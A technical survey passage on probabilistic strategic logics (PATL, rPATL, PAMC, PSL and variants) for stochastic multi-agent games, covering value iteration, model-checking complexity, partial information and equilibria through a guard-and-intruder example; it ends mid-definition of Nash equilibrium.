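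If players move simultaneously, this argument no longer works, because the best known strategies may involve arbitrary probabilities. According to *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025), the corresponding problem is in PSPACE, but whether it is PSPACE-complete is unknown. The proof describes the unknown values with polynomial equations and inequalities, then uses an algorithm to decide whether any real numbers satisfy them. Checking a PATL formula requires answering only one such question for each strategic operator and state. PATL model checking is therefore also in PSPACE, and in NP ∩ co-NP for turn-based games, if every threshold is read as a condition on the value. The algorithms for solving the equations are very slow in practice, so tools use value iteration instead.

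### Values that are not fractions

Simultaneous moves can also make the value irrational. Change the nightly game so that an uncovered door always gives way. If the guard meets the intruder at the left door, the guard makes an arrest and the game ends. At the right door the guard makes an arrest only half the time, and otherwise the intruder escapes and comes back the next night. Let x be the guard's value for eventually making an arrest:

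| | Intruder tries left | Intruder tries right |
|---|---|---|
| Guard covers left | 1 | 0 |
| Guard covers right | 0 | (1 + x)/2 |

A guard who covers the left door with probability p makes an arrest with probability p against an attempt on the left and (1 − p)(1 + x)/2 against an attempt on the right. The two are equal at p = (1 + x)/(3 + x), and this p is also the value of the table. But the value of the table has to be x again, since the game starts over each night. So

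x = (1 + x)/(3 + x), or x² + 2x − 1 = 0,

which gives x = √2 − 1, about 0.414. The equation is quadratic because the guard's best probabilities depend on what another night is worth, and that worth depends on the guard's probabilities. In a turn-based game with rational transition probabilities this cannot happen. Fixing the two optimal deterministic strategies leaves a finite Markov chain, and its probabilities solve linear equations with rational coefficients.

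Value iteration never reaches √2 − 1 exactly, because each round produces a fraction. It has to stop somewhere, and the question is when.

### When to stop

Programs usually stop value iteration when a round changes the values by less than some small tolerance, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose that each night the intruder gets in with probability one in ten million, the guard makes an arrest with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. By symmetry, the intruder eventually gets in with probability 1/2. Value iteration starts at 0, and when it has reached x, the next round adds (1 − 2x)/10,000,000. This is less than a millionth of x once x exceeds 1/12. With a relative tolerance of one in a million, a program would stop after about 900,000 rounds and return 0.083.

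Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a rule of this kind and point out that the rule does not guarantee any particular accuracy. Their algorithm first analyses the game graph to find the states whose value is exactly 0 or 1. This can save many rounds, but it would not help in this example.

The remedy is to compute a second sequence that starts at 1 and comes down. The true value always lies between the two, so the program can stop once they are close. In the arrest game this works very well:

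| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4286 |
| 3 | 0.4118 | 0.4167 |
| 4 | 0.4138 | 0.4146 |

In other games the upper bound gets stuck. Grobelna and colleagues change the hide-or-run game so that a runner who leaves the bush while the thrower waits gets home with probability 1/3, slips and gets wet with probability 1/3, and stays where they are with probability 1/3. The runner's value is 1/2, and the lower bound rises towards it through 0.25 and 0.36, but the upper bound stays at 1. A hiding runner either gets home, which is worth 1, or is still behind the bush, where the upper bound from the previous round is also 1. So hiding seems to be worth 1 in every round, although a runner who hides forever may never get home. Each round replaces a bound x by (1 + x)/(4 − 2x), which leaves both 1/2 and 1 unchanged.

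The trouble comes from end components, which are sets of states where the players could together keep the game forever. Grobelna and colleagues add a step called deflating, which lowers the upper bounds inside such a set to what the player can get by leaving it. A runner who leaves the bush while the thrower waits is as likely to get home as to get wet, so leaving is worth only 1/2.

Their stopping rule is the first correct one for games with simultaneous moves. Of two earlier published attempts, one could produce supposed upper bounds that were below the true value, and the other failed to converge on games with end components. The new rule doesn't improve the worst case, in which the number of rounds is doubly exponential in the number of states, but it lets the program stop early, with a guarantee, in games where the bounds meet quickly.

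### Rewards

rPATL adds a reward operator to PATL's probability operator. A reward structure attaches numbers to states or to joint actions, such as energy used or time passed. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Rʳ≥x[F φ] means that C can ensure that the expected total of reward r, collected until φ first becomes true, is at least x, whatever the others do.

For the guard, let the structure "nights" give 1 for each visit to "night". Then

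⟨⟨guard⟩⟩R^nights≥3.5 [F in]

means that the guard can make the expected number of nights up to and including the break-in at least 3.5. Each night counts 1 and, under best play, leads to another with probability 11/15. The value x therefore satisfies x = 1 + (11/15)x, which gives x = 3.75, and the formula is true. The guard cannot keep the house safe forever with any positive probability, but can hold out for nearly four nights on average.

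Two other reward operators have a fixed time limit. C≤k adds up the rewards of the first k steps, and I=k takes only the reward of the state reached after k steps. With C≤3, the guard's value is 1 + 0.733 + 0.538, or about 2.27 nights.

If a play never reaches the target, Kwiatkowska and colleagues count its reward as infinite. This makes sense for costs. One of their examples concerns two robots that move on a grid at the same time, and the formula

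⟨⟨rbt₂⟩⟩R^crash≤1.5 [F goal₂]

means that the second robot can keep its expected number of crashes before reaching its goal at or below 1.5. Without the convention, the robot could satisfy it by never setting off, since it would then have no crashes. The convention works less well when a coalition wants a large reward. A player who is supposed to collect coins on the way to an exit could get an infinite reward by never going to the exit, even without collecting any coins. The original rPATL of Chen and colleagues has several variants of the operator, which differ in how they treat such plays.

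Counting a run that never reaches the goal as infinite also complicates the computation. Suppose a robot can wait, which uses no energy, or drive to its goal, which uses 5 units, and the aim is to use as little as possible. It has to drive, because waiting forever counts as infinite, so the value is 5. But value iteration from 0 takes the smaller of 0 (wait) and 5 (drive) and stays at 0. The algorithm therefore first replaces the zero reward with a small positive number, so that each round of waiting adds to the estimate until it reaches 5. A second run starts from this estimate with the original rewards and stays at 5. When some rewards are negative, the estimates may oscillate forever, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues exclude games in which this could happen.

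Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, adds a different kind of reward condition to ATL*. A coalition must have a single strategy that both achieves its temporal goal and guarantees a lower bound on the long-run average reward, but the systems in that work are not stochastic.

### PRISM-games

PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, implements the algorithms of Kwiatkowska and colleagues. The user describes the agents, their actions and the transition probabilities in PRISM's modelling language and enters an rPATL formula. If the user replaces the threshold with a question mark, the tool computes the value instead. For example, the query ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩Pmax=?[G≤3 ¬in] gives the guard's value for three nights, 0.394. The tool can also construct a corresponding strategy, which here covers the left door with probability 2/3 every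 night.

PRISM's developers released the first version of PRISM-games in 2013, for turn-based games. Version 3.0 added simultaneous moves and operators for equilibria in 2020. The current version is 3.2.2, which the PRISM website announced in January 2026. PRISM itself is numbered separately, and its version 4.11 came out in October 2026.

Software for turn-based games is still better than software for games with simultaneous moves. Several tools besides PRISM-games can solve turn-based games, and PRISM-games can store them in decision diagrams, a compact format that exploits regularities in large models. Parker notes that it is unclear how to do the same for simultaneous moves, because linear programs do not fit this format well. Other work has extended PRISM-games. For example, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) allows for uncertainty about the probabilities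 in the model.

### Fixpoints instead of temporal operators

The difficulties with stopping and with irrational values arise because PATL adds up probabilities over an unlimited number of steps. *Probabilistic Alternating-Time µ-Calculus* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposes a logic, PAMC, that avoids this. In PAMC, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d φ means that C can make φ true in the next state with probability at least d. To describe longer behaviour, PAMC uses fixpoints, which are sets of states that a formula maps to themselves.

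There are two fixpoint operators. νZ stands for the largest such set, and the algorithm finds it by starting with all states and removing those that fail the condition. Take

νZ.(¬in ∧ ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 Z).

Z starts with both "night" and "in". The first round removes "in", because ¬in is false there. The second round checks whether the guard can stay in {night} for one step with probability at least 0.7. The guard can do so with probability 11/15, so "night" stays and the algorithm stops. The formula is true in "night". If the threshold were 0.75, the second round would remove "night" too, and the formula would be false there.

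μZ stands for the smallest such set, which the algorithm finds by starting with no states and adding those that meet the condition. In μZ.(in ∨ ⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩≥0.3 Z), the first round adds "in". The second round doesn't add "night", because the intruder can get in on any one night with probability at most 4/15, which is less than 0.3.

PATL gives a different answer in both cases because it applies its threshold to the probability of the whole play, while PAMC applies its threshold to each step separately. The PATL formula ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 G¬in is false in the nightly game, although the ν-formula with the same threshold is true. The PATL formula ⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩≥0.3 F in is true, since the intruder eventually gets in with probability 1, although the μ-formula is false. The ν-formula is in effect the endless version of the nested formula ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 X ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 X … from the previous section. It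 suits a guard who has to meet a standard every night, but gives little information about how long the house will stay safe.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* that neither PATL nor PAMC can express everything the other can. Their proof uses systems in which no agent has a choice, where the two logics reduce to older logics for Markov chains that were already known to be incomparable. Intuitively, PAMC can't add up many small probabilities into a total of, say, 0.5, while a PATL formula has only a fixed number of nested operators, so it can't impose a threshold on every step of an endless play. In systems without chance, PAMC can express everything in ATL and ATL*.

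PAMC is easier to check than PATL. Each step needs only the value of a single matrix game, which a linear program computes exactly. Each fixpoint takes finitely many rounds because there are finitely many states to add or remove. Model checking is in UP ∩ co-UP, a subclass of NP ∩ co-NP in which each answer has exactly one proof of the required kind. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential only in how deeply the formula alternates dependent μ and ν operators.

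Zhang and colleagues also list a similarly low bound for PATL. They cite Alur and colleagues' article on ATL and a paper on a logic for Markov chains, but neither covers stochastic games, so the PSPACE bound is safer for simultaneous moves.

PAMC's other advantage concerns satisfiability, which is whether a formula is true in any system. Checking satisfiability can reveal contradictions in a specification before anyone builds a model. For example, no system satisfies both ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 safe and ⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩≥0.4 ¬safe, because if both agents played the strategies that guarantee these bounds, the probabilities of safe and ¬safe would add up to at least 1.1. Song and colleagues prove that satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete for PAMC and that every satisfiable formula has a finite model. Zhang and colleagues show that one such model is at most exponentially larger than the formula. In 2024, they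 described the satisfiability question as open for PATL, even for the part of the logic that concerns Markov chains. They provide a PAMC plugin for the model checker ePMC and a satisfiability solver called PAMCSolver.

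## What changes when agents see only part of the state or cannot remember?

The algorithms so far let every agent see the current state before acting, but many agents see only part of it. A card player does not see the other hands, and a bidder does not know what rivals are willing to pay. To model this, a game structure gets a relation ∼ₐ for each agent a, which links the states that are indistinguishable to a. The agent must have the same actions in linked states, since otherwise it could tell them apart by their available actions. A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action, or the same distribution over actions, in indistinguishable states.

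### A weak lock that the guard cannot locate

Suppose that the weaker lock may be on either door. In the state "night-L" it is on the left door, as before, and in "night-R" it is on the right. The intruder has studied the locks and knows which state holds. The guard does not. For a single night, the probabilities of staying safe are:

| Guard covers | Intruder tries | Safe in night-L | Safe in night-R |
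|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1 | 1 |
| left | right | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| right | left | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| right | right | 1 | 1 |

Let the guard cover the left door with probability p. Uniformity requires the same p in both states. In night-L, the probability of a safe night is 0.2 + 0.8p against an attempt on the left and 1 − 0.4p against one on the right, as before. In night-R, the corresponding probabilities are 0.6 + 0.4p and 1 − 0.8p.

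Suppose the state is night-L. The guard has the objective ability to guarantee safety with probability 0.7, because some uniform strategy achieves this from the actual state. Choosing p = 2/3, for example, guarantees 11/15. But the guard has no reason to prefer p = 2/3 to p = 1/3, which is the best choice in night-R, where p = 2/3 guarantees only 7/15. Subjective ability requires a single strategy that works from every state that looks like the actual one. The guard must then make the smallest of the four probabilities as large as possible by choosing p = 1/2, which guarantees 3/5, less than the required 0.7.

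| Guard's guarantee in night-L | With randomising | Without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 11/15 | 3/5 |
| Subjective | 3/5 | 1/5 |

Objective ability is the right notion when a designer who knows where the weak lock is programs the guard in advance, and subjective ability is right when the guard has to pick the strategy. The notation does not show which kind of ability the author meant or whether the guard may randomise.

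For a coalition, the logic must also specify which states a strategy has to work from. Suppose Ann and Bob guard the building together, and only Ann can inspect the locks. In the 2024 paper by Belardinelli and colleagues, a subjective strategy must work from every state that at least one member considers possible, so the team must allow for night-R because Bob cannot rule it out. Huang, Su and Zhang (2012), in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic of Incomplete Information and Synchronous Perfect Recall*, require the strategy to work only from states that no member can rule out. This fits a team that pools its information before choosing a strategy.

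Huang and colleagues also average over the remaining states instead of taking the worst one, and weight each state by its probability given what the coalition has observed. If the guard is 90% sure that the weak lock is on the left, p = 2/3 gives 0.9 · 11/15 + 0.1 · 7/15, or about 0.707. If both states are equally likely, the best average is 3/5, and every p from 1/3 to 2/3 achieves it.

All these definitions let the opponents use any strategy, as if they saw everything. This cautious assumption can lower the probability of success that the coalition can guarantee. If a fair coin placed the weak lock and the intruder knew no more than the guard, each uncovered door would give way with probability 0.6 on average, and a guard who tossed a coin would keep the night safe with probability 0.7. Against the informed intruder, the guard can guarantee a safe night with probability only 0.6.

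### Why perfect recall makes the problem undecidable

An agent who cannot see the state can still learn about it over time. Suppose that every night one of the doors rattles, and with probability 0.7 it is the one with the weak lock. A guard who starts with even odds and hears n more rattles on the left than on the right should give odds of (7/3)ⁿ to 1 that the weak lock is on the left. The best action may depend on these odds, which can take infinitely many values.

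Without chance, the agent only has to keep track of the set of states it might be in, and a game with finitely many states has finitely many such sets. Checking what a single agent with perfect recall can achieve is therefore decidable in ATL*. Huang and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that adding probabilities makes the same problem undecidable.

Their proof starts from probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states and read a word letter by letter. After each letter, the automaton moves to a random state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some word leaves it in an accepting state with probability above 1/2.

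We can turn this question into a game for one agent. The agent's actions are the letters of the alphabet, plus an action "stop" that leads to "win" from an accepting state and to "lose" from any other. All states before the end look the same to the agent, so it learns nothing while it plays, and a deterministic strategy with perfect recall amounts to a fixed word. Randomising does not help, because it only averages over words. So ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩>1/2 F win is true exactly if the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. An algorithm for checking such formulas would therefore decide whether such a word exists, which no algorithm can do in general. A program that tries longer and longer words will eventually find one if it exists, but will run forever if none does.

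Huang and colleagues also identify a part of PATL* that stays decidable for one agent with perfect recall. Its only temporal operator is X, since it omits U and therefore F and G. A formula such as ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.39 XXX¬in concerns only the next three steps, and there are only finitely many histories of that length. Their algorithm for this part takes doubly exponential time.

### Guess, prune, check

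Taking away the coalition's memory makes the whole of PATL decidable again. If the coalition also may not randomise, it has only finitely many strategies. The 2023 paper by Belardinelli and colleagues evaluates a formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d ψ in three steps:

1. Guess a uniform strategy, which is one action for each member and each group of states that the member cannot tell apart.
2. Prune the game by deleting every transition that does not fit this strategy, and merge the opponents into one player.
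3. Check whether that player, who now faces only chance, can push the probability of ψ below d.

The third step takes polynomial time, as it does whenever only the opponents have choices left. Evaluating a single operator is therefore in NP. The algorithm again evaluates nested operators from the inside out, which puts the problem in Δ₂ᵖ.

The matching lower bound comes from ATL. Model checking ATL for memoryless agents with partial information was already known to be Δ₂ᵖ-complete, and games without chance are a special case of stochastic games. Adding chance therefore leaves the problem in the same complexity class.

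A small game adapted from Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, shows why partial information makes winning strategies so hard to find. A referee draws a clause, such as "x or not-y or z", at random from a list. The referee then asks the agent for the value of each variable in turn, and the agent wins if some answer makes the clause true. The agent sees the variable's name but not the clause. A deterministic memoryless strategy is therefore a single assignment of true or false to all the variables, and it wins with probability 1 only if it makes every clause true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. An agent who could see the clause would only need to pick one of its variables and give the value that makes the clause true.

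These classes measure the computation needed relative to the number of states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) instead studies systems given as compact descriptions, so writing down even one strategy may take exponential space. It re-examines an earlier work's classification of the problem for ATL as NEXP-complete, where NEXP is the version of NP that allows exponential time.

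Model checking PATL* with deterministic strategies is 2EXPTIME-complete, not PSPACE-complete as the 2024 paper by Belardinelli and colleagues concludes using the same three steps. After pruning, the opponents can still react to each random event as it happens, and deciding whether they can spoil an arbitrary temporal goal is 2EXPTIME-complete. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to prove 2EXPTIME-hardness for a related logic, with a formula in which the coalition is empty. An empty coalition has no strategy to restrict, so the argument also applies here. The upper bound holds because an algorithm can try all the deterministic strategies one after another in doubly exponential time. The PSPACE bound holds if every coalition in the formula contains all the agents, because pruning then leaves a Markov chain with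 no opponents.

### Randomising without memory

Randomising can hide an agent's intentions. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that it can also simulate memory to a certain extent. Suppose a memoryless robot must pass through two rooms that look alike. Button x opens the first room and button y the second, and the wrong button does nothing. A deterministic robot always presses the same button, so it never gets through both rooms. A robot that chooses a button by tossing a coin at every step gets through with probability 1. How well randomising replaces memory depends on what happens after a mistake. If the wrong button sets off an alarm that ends the attempt, a memoryless robot that presses x with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, while a robot with one bit of memory always succeeds.

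Guess-and-check fails here because there are infinitely many randomised strategies. Belardinelli and colleagues instead translate the question into the theory of the reals, which covers statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, "there is" and "for all". Algorithms exist that decide whether any such statement is true.

In the hidden-lock game, let q and q′ be the probabilities with which the intruder tries the left door in night-L and in night-R. The guard can subjectively guarantee 0.6 if there is a p from 0 to 1 such that, for all q and q′ from 0 to 1,

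q(0.2 + 0.8p) + (1 − q)(1 − 0.4p) ≥ 0.6 and

q′(0.6 + 0.4p) + (1 − q′)(1 − 0.8p) ≥ 0.6.

This is true, with p = 1/2 as the only solution. The same p appears in both lines because the strategy is uniform. Objective ability in night-L requires only the first line.

In a game with many steps, the success probabilities become variables too. Let r(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from state s. It is 1 in a goal state and 0 where the goal is out of reach by definition. Everywhere else, r(s) equals the average of r over the possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities and by the agents' choices. For a goal of the form F φ or φ₁ U φ₂ and a threshold "at least d", the statement is then:

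*There are probabilities for the coalition's choices such that, for all probabilities for the opponents' choices, every non-negative solution r of the equations has r(s) ≥ d in the starting state s.*

The word "every" matters because the equations can have several solutions. If the runner in the hide-or-run game never runs and the thrower never throws, the equation for the starting state is r = r, which any number solves, although the true probability of getting home is 0. In general, the true probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution, so they meet a lower bound exactly when all non-negative solutions do.

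Formula (4), as printed in the 2024 paper, has a different quantifier order. It begins "there are values r and coalition probabilities such that for all opponents' probabilities", which fixes the success probabilities r before the opponents choose, so the same r must fit every reply. Suppose that in the one-night game the intruder may also stay at home. The night is then safe with probability 1 if the intruder stays at home, and with a lower probability if the intruder tries a badly covered door. No single r fits both, so the printed formula is false for every threshold, although the guard can guarantee 11/15. The formula also requires every possible choice of the opponents' numbers to be probabilities, instead of considering only choices that are. This alone makes it false whenever there is an opponent, because the possible choices include numbers such as −1.

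Both mistakes are easy to repair, and the repaired formula still supports Belardinelli and colleagues' conclusion that PATL model checking with randomised memoryless strategies is in EXPTIME. The algorithm's running time depends mainly on the number of variables and on how often the formula switches between "there is" and "for all". The repaired formula switches once. For goals with G, which turn into upper bounds on F as in value iteration, it switches twice, because an upper bound holds if some non-negative solution meets it. PSL's algorithm also translates the question into a statement about real numbers.

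The paper proves that the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-hard. Randomising does not make it easy, because each variable comes up only once in a play of the referee's game, and a strategy that wins with probability 1 therefore cannot give a wrong answer with positive probability.

Belardinelli and colleagues left a gap between Δ₂ᵖ and EXPTIME, which later work narrows. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) recalls James Renegar's result that polynomial memory is enough to decide statements about the reals with a fixed number of switches between "for all" and "there exists". Applied to the repaired statement, this lowers the upper bound from EXPTIME to PSPACE. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) goes further and places all such statements in the counting hierarchy, a family of complexity classes inside PSPACE based on counting a problem's solutions.

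The lower bound uses the class ∃ℝ, which includes NP and contains the problems that reduce to statements with "there are real numbers such that" and no "for all". Berthon and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that deciding whether one agent who sees part of the state and has a fixed amount of memory can reach a target with at least a given probability is ∃ℝ-complete. PATL model checking is therefore at least that hard, but its exact complexity for coalitions with opponents remains open. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) proves that the one-agent problem is still NP-complete when the agent has a small memory and wants to reach the target with probability as close to 1 as it likes.

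Belardinelli and colleagues did not establish the complexity of PATL* with randomised strategies, but guessed that it lies between PSPACE and 2EXPTIME. The argument with the empty coalition raises the lower bound to 2EXPTIME. They sketched an algorithm that would match this bound, but left open whether the idea works.

### Between no memory and full memory

Memoryless strategies can be too weak even when very little memory would be enough. Suppose that a fair coin decides which door gets the weak lock, and that a display shows the guard the result at dusk but goes dark before night. A memoryless guard can act only on what is visible at night, when the display is dark, and so can guarantee a safe night only with probability 3/5, calculated before the coin toss. A guard who uses one bit of memory to store the result can guarantee 11/15.

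Natural strategies limit how complicated a strategy may be to write down. In the 2024 paper by Berthon and colleagues, a natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action or a distribution over actions. The agent goes through the list and follows the first rule whose condition holds. For the guard with the display, three rules are enough:

1. If the display has shown "left", cover the left door with probability 2/3.
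2. If the display has shown "right", cover the left door with probability 1/3.
3. Otherwise, cover the left door.

The conditions here refer to the past. Berthon and colleagues write such conditions as regular expressions, which are patterns that a history can match. In the memoryless version a condition may concern only the current state. The size of a strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions, and the logic NatPATL puts a limit k on this size into the operator. In a model of an electronic election,

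⟨⟨voter⟩⟩ₖ≥0.9 F (sigOk ∨ sigFail)

means that the voter has a strategy of size at most k that, with probability at least 0.9, eventually establishes whether the signature on the vote is correct. A large k would make the formula easier to satisfy but less useful, since few voters would follow a long list of instructions. Berthon and colleagues point out that people often ignore systems that are hard to use, even systems that meet their security requirements.

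The paper states that NatPATL model checking with deterministic strategies is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, but its theorems show only that the problem is in Δ₂ᵖ and NP-hard. The algorithm in the proof guesses the rules and then checks them in polynomial time. The polynomial bound is clear if the rules' conditions concern only the current state. If the conditions are regular expressions, tracking which ones the history matches can take exponentially many memory states, and the proof does not address this step. For randomised natural strategies, Berthon and colleagues give an upper bound of EXPSPACE.

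Berthon and colleagues (2026) limit the amount of memory more directly. They give each member of a coalition a finite automaton with n memory states, which updates its memory state after each observation and chooses an action based on its memory state and the latest observation. They prove with a simple game that this is more powerful than remembering the last k observations. The agent passes through a blue or a red room, spends an unpredictable time in a corridor, and then has to choose the door of the same colour as the room. An automaton with two memory states can always choose correctly, but an agent that remembers only the last k observations has forgotten the colour after k steps in the corridor, however large k is.

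Giving strategies a fixed amount of memory has little effect on the complexity class, because a strategy with n memory states is a memoryless strategy in a game whose size is multiplied by n for each coalition member. However, no algorithm can determine in general how much memory is enough. A formula that is false with ten memory states may be true with eleven.

The same paper is mainly about uncertainty in the transition probabilities. In one example, two companies share a river, and each either treats its waste water or discharges it untreated. When the water quality is normal, one company can make it high at the next step with probability 0.5 by treating its waste water. If every transition probability may be off by 0.05, the company can no longer guarantee 0.5, because the true probability may be 0.45. Together, the two companies can still guarantee high quality with probability 0.95.

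Berthon and colleagues define a formula as robustly true if it is true for every admissible value of the unknown probabilities, so the coalition can use a different strategy for each value. Their algorithms apply a stricter requirement, because they choose one strategy first and then test it against all the values. In the two-door example, suppose an uncovered left door gives way with probability 0.4 + x and an uncovered right door with probability 0.8 − x, where x is between 0 and 0.4. For each x the guard has a strategy that keeps the night safe with probability at least 0.7, and the hardest case is x = 0.2, where the locks are equally good. But no single strategy guarantees more than 0.6 for all x. As with an unseen state, the question is whether the strategy may depend on something the guard does not know, and a guard who does not know x needs the stricter requirement.

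With deterministic strategies of fixed memory, the stricter problem is in Σ₂ᵖ (NP with access to a solver for NP problems) if the errors are independent and bounded, or if the number of unknown parameters is fixed. If the number of parameters is unlimited and the coalition may randomise, the problem translates into statements about the reals whose quantifiers switch twice between "there exists" and "for all". These are upper bounds, and the paper leaves matching lower bounds open.

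### Knowledge and uncertainty as goals

An agent's goal is often to get information or to keep it from someone else. The operator Kₐ expresses knowledge: Kₐ Φ is true in a state if Φ is true in every state that a cannot distinguish from it. In night-L the guard does not know that the weak lock is on the left, because the guard cannot distinguish night-L from night-R, where this is false. With subjective ability, Kₐ does not have to be added as a separate operator. Belardinelli and colleagues (2024) define Kₐ Φ as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩>0 (⊥ U Φ). Since ⊥ is never true, Φ has to be true immediately, and subjective ability requires this in all the states that look the same to a.

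Suppose that Ann votes and that Bob would like to find out how. A secret ballot should satisfy

¬⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩≥2/3 F ⋁ₜ (K_Bob votedₜ ∨ K_Bob ¬votedₜ),

where votedₜ means that Ann voted for option t and ⋁ₜ means "for at least one t". In words, Bob has no strategy that guarantees, with probability at least 2/3, that he will at some point know whether Ann voted for some option. Belardinelli and colleagues explain their formula for anonymity in this way, but the formula they print has G and two negated K operators, and so denies that Bob can make sure of staying ignorant. It is true of an election that publishes every ballot and false of one that keeps every ballot secret.

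An agent either knows something or does not, and a Bob who is 99% sure does not know. Jamroga, Godziszewski and Murano (2025), in *Strategies, Credences, and Shannon Entropy*, therefore add two kinds of operator to PATL. In the logic PATLC, Kₐ≥q Φ means that agent a's degree of belief in Φ, called a credence, is at least q. In PATLH, Hₐ≥m{Φ₁, …, Φₙ} means that a's uncertainty about which of the listed formulas are true is at least m bits. This uncertainty is measured by Shannon entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible combinations of truth values, where p is the probability that a gives to a combination. It is 0 for an agent who is certain and 1 bit for an agent who finds both answers to a yes-or-no question equally likely.

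In their example a voter votes for or against a proposal A, and a coercer then receives a hint that is right with probability 0.7. The coercer's uncertainty is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.881 bits. The formula

⟨⟨voter⟩⟩≥1 X H_coercer≥0.88 {A}

is therefore true before the vote. Jamroga and colleagues write G where this formula has X. That would include the moment before the vote, when the coercer is certain that no vote for A exists yet and the uncertainty is 0.

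In one example, a referendum on two proposals, the coercer's uncertainty must stay at 1.8 bits or more. Opinion polls put support at 60% and 70%. If the two votes are independent, a coercer who knows only the polls has about 1.85 bits of uncertainty, so the requirement lets the coercer learn almost nothing more.

Entropy measures how sure an agent is, but not whether the agent is right. If one agent gives a true statement probability 3/4 and another gives it 1/4, both have an uncertainty of 0.81 bits. PATLC can distinguish these two agents, but PATLH cannot. Jamroga and colleagues also claim that PATLC can express everything that PATLH can, but their proof fails. It assumes that a bound on entropy is equivalent to a finite combination of bounds on individual probabilities. With two facts there are four combinations of truth values, and the distributions over them with at least 1.8 bits of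 entropy form a region with a curved boundary, which no finite number of such bounds can describe exactly. Jamroga and colleagues only conjecture that PATLH formulas can be exponentially shorter than PATLC formulas for the same property.

Model checking is Δ₂ᵖ-complete for both logics if the coalition uses deterministic memoryless strategies, so the new operators do not raise the complexity in this case. This is because the model lists each agent's credences for every state, and the algorithm only has to add them up or compute an entropy. It does not have to compute what an agent would infer from a history of observations, which is the step that makes model checking undecidable under perfect recall. However, the listed credences do not change with the agents' strategies. If the voter always votes for A and the coercer knows this, the coercer is certain of the vote, but the model still puts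 the coercer's uncertainty at 0.88 bits.

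## Can a logic express Nash equilibrium in randomised strategies?

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each agent such that no agent gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the guard and the intruder choose the left door. The two-door game has one equilibrium, p = 2/3 and q = 1/3. These strategies also guarantee each side its value, as equilibrium strategies do in every zero-sum game but not necessarily in other games.

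Suppose the valuables are behind the right door, so the intruder's payoff is 2 for getting in on the right and 1 for getting in on the left. The intruder's expected payoff is now 0.8(1 − p) from trying the left door and 2 · 0.4p = 0.8p from trying the right, and these are equal at p = 1/2. The guard still cares only about a safe night, and so is still indifferent between the doors only at q = 1/3. There is no equilibrium in which either player always chooses the same door, because the other would adapt and the first would then want to switch. The only equilibrium is therefore p = 1/2 and q = 1/3. The night is still safe with probability 11/15 in equilibrium, but the guard's equilibrium strategy guarantees a safe night with probability only 0.6.

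PATL is not suited to describing this situation. First, the equilibrium condition compares the intruder's payoff with the payoff from every alternative strategy. None of these payoffs is known beforehand, and PATL can compare probabilities only with constants. Second, the payoffs must be measured against the same guard strategy, but each PATL operator picks its strategies afresh, so a second operator cannot refer to the strategy that made the first one true. In *Probabilistic Strategy Logic*, Aminof and colleagues report a widespread belief that such logics cannot express Nash equilibrium, but they do not claim a proof.

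### Naming strategies

PSL, the logic with named strategies, has a grammar of three lines, for history formulas φ, arithmetic terms τ and path formulas ψ:

- φ ::= fact | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ∃x.φ | τ ≤ τ
- τ ::= c | τ⁻¹ | τ − τ | τ + τ | τ × τ | P_β(ψ)
- ψ ::= φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | Xψ | ψ U ψ

Here x stands for a strategy, c for a rational number, and ∃x for "there is a strategy x such that", while ∀x abbreviates ¬∃x¬. A binding β is a function that assigns each agent one of the named strategies, and P_β(ψ) is the probability of ψ when all agents follow these strategies. Below, the subscript x,y means that the guard plays x and the intruder plays y.

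PSL evaluates a history formula after a finite history, and a strategy continues from that point with its memory intact. If the guard alternates between the doors and a formula refers to the guard's strategy after three nights, the strategy continues with the fourth night rather than restarting.

A binding may give two agents the same strategy. They then follow the same rule but randomise independently, because PSL always multiplies the probabilities of their actions. A formula can therefore describe what happens when several identical robots run the same program.

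### From payoffs to equilibria

An agent's payoff in PSL is a weighted sum of probabilities, with one weight for each goal. In the game with the valuables, the payoffs are

- E_guard(x,y) = P_{x,y}(G¬in),
- E_intruder(x,y) = P_{x,y}(F in-left) + 2 · P_{x,y}(F in-right).

The intruder's strategy y is a best response to x if no other strategy does better against x:

BR_intruder(x,y) = ∀y′ (E_intruder(x,y′) ≤ E_intruder(x,y)).

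The guard's formula BR_guard(x,y) is similar, with x′ in place of x and y held fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of best responses:

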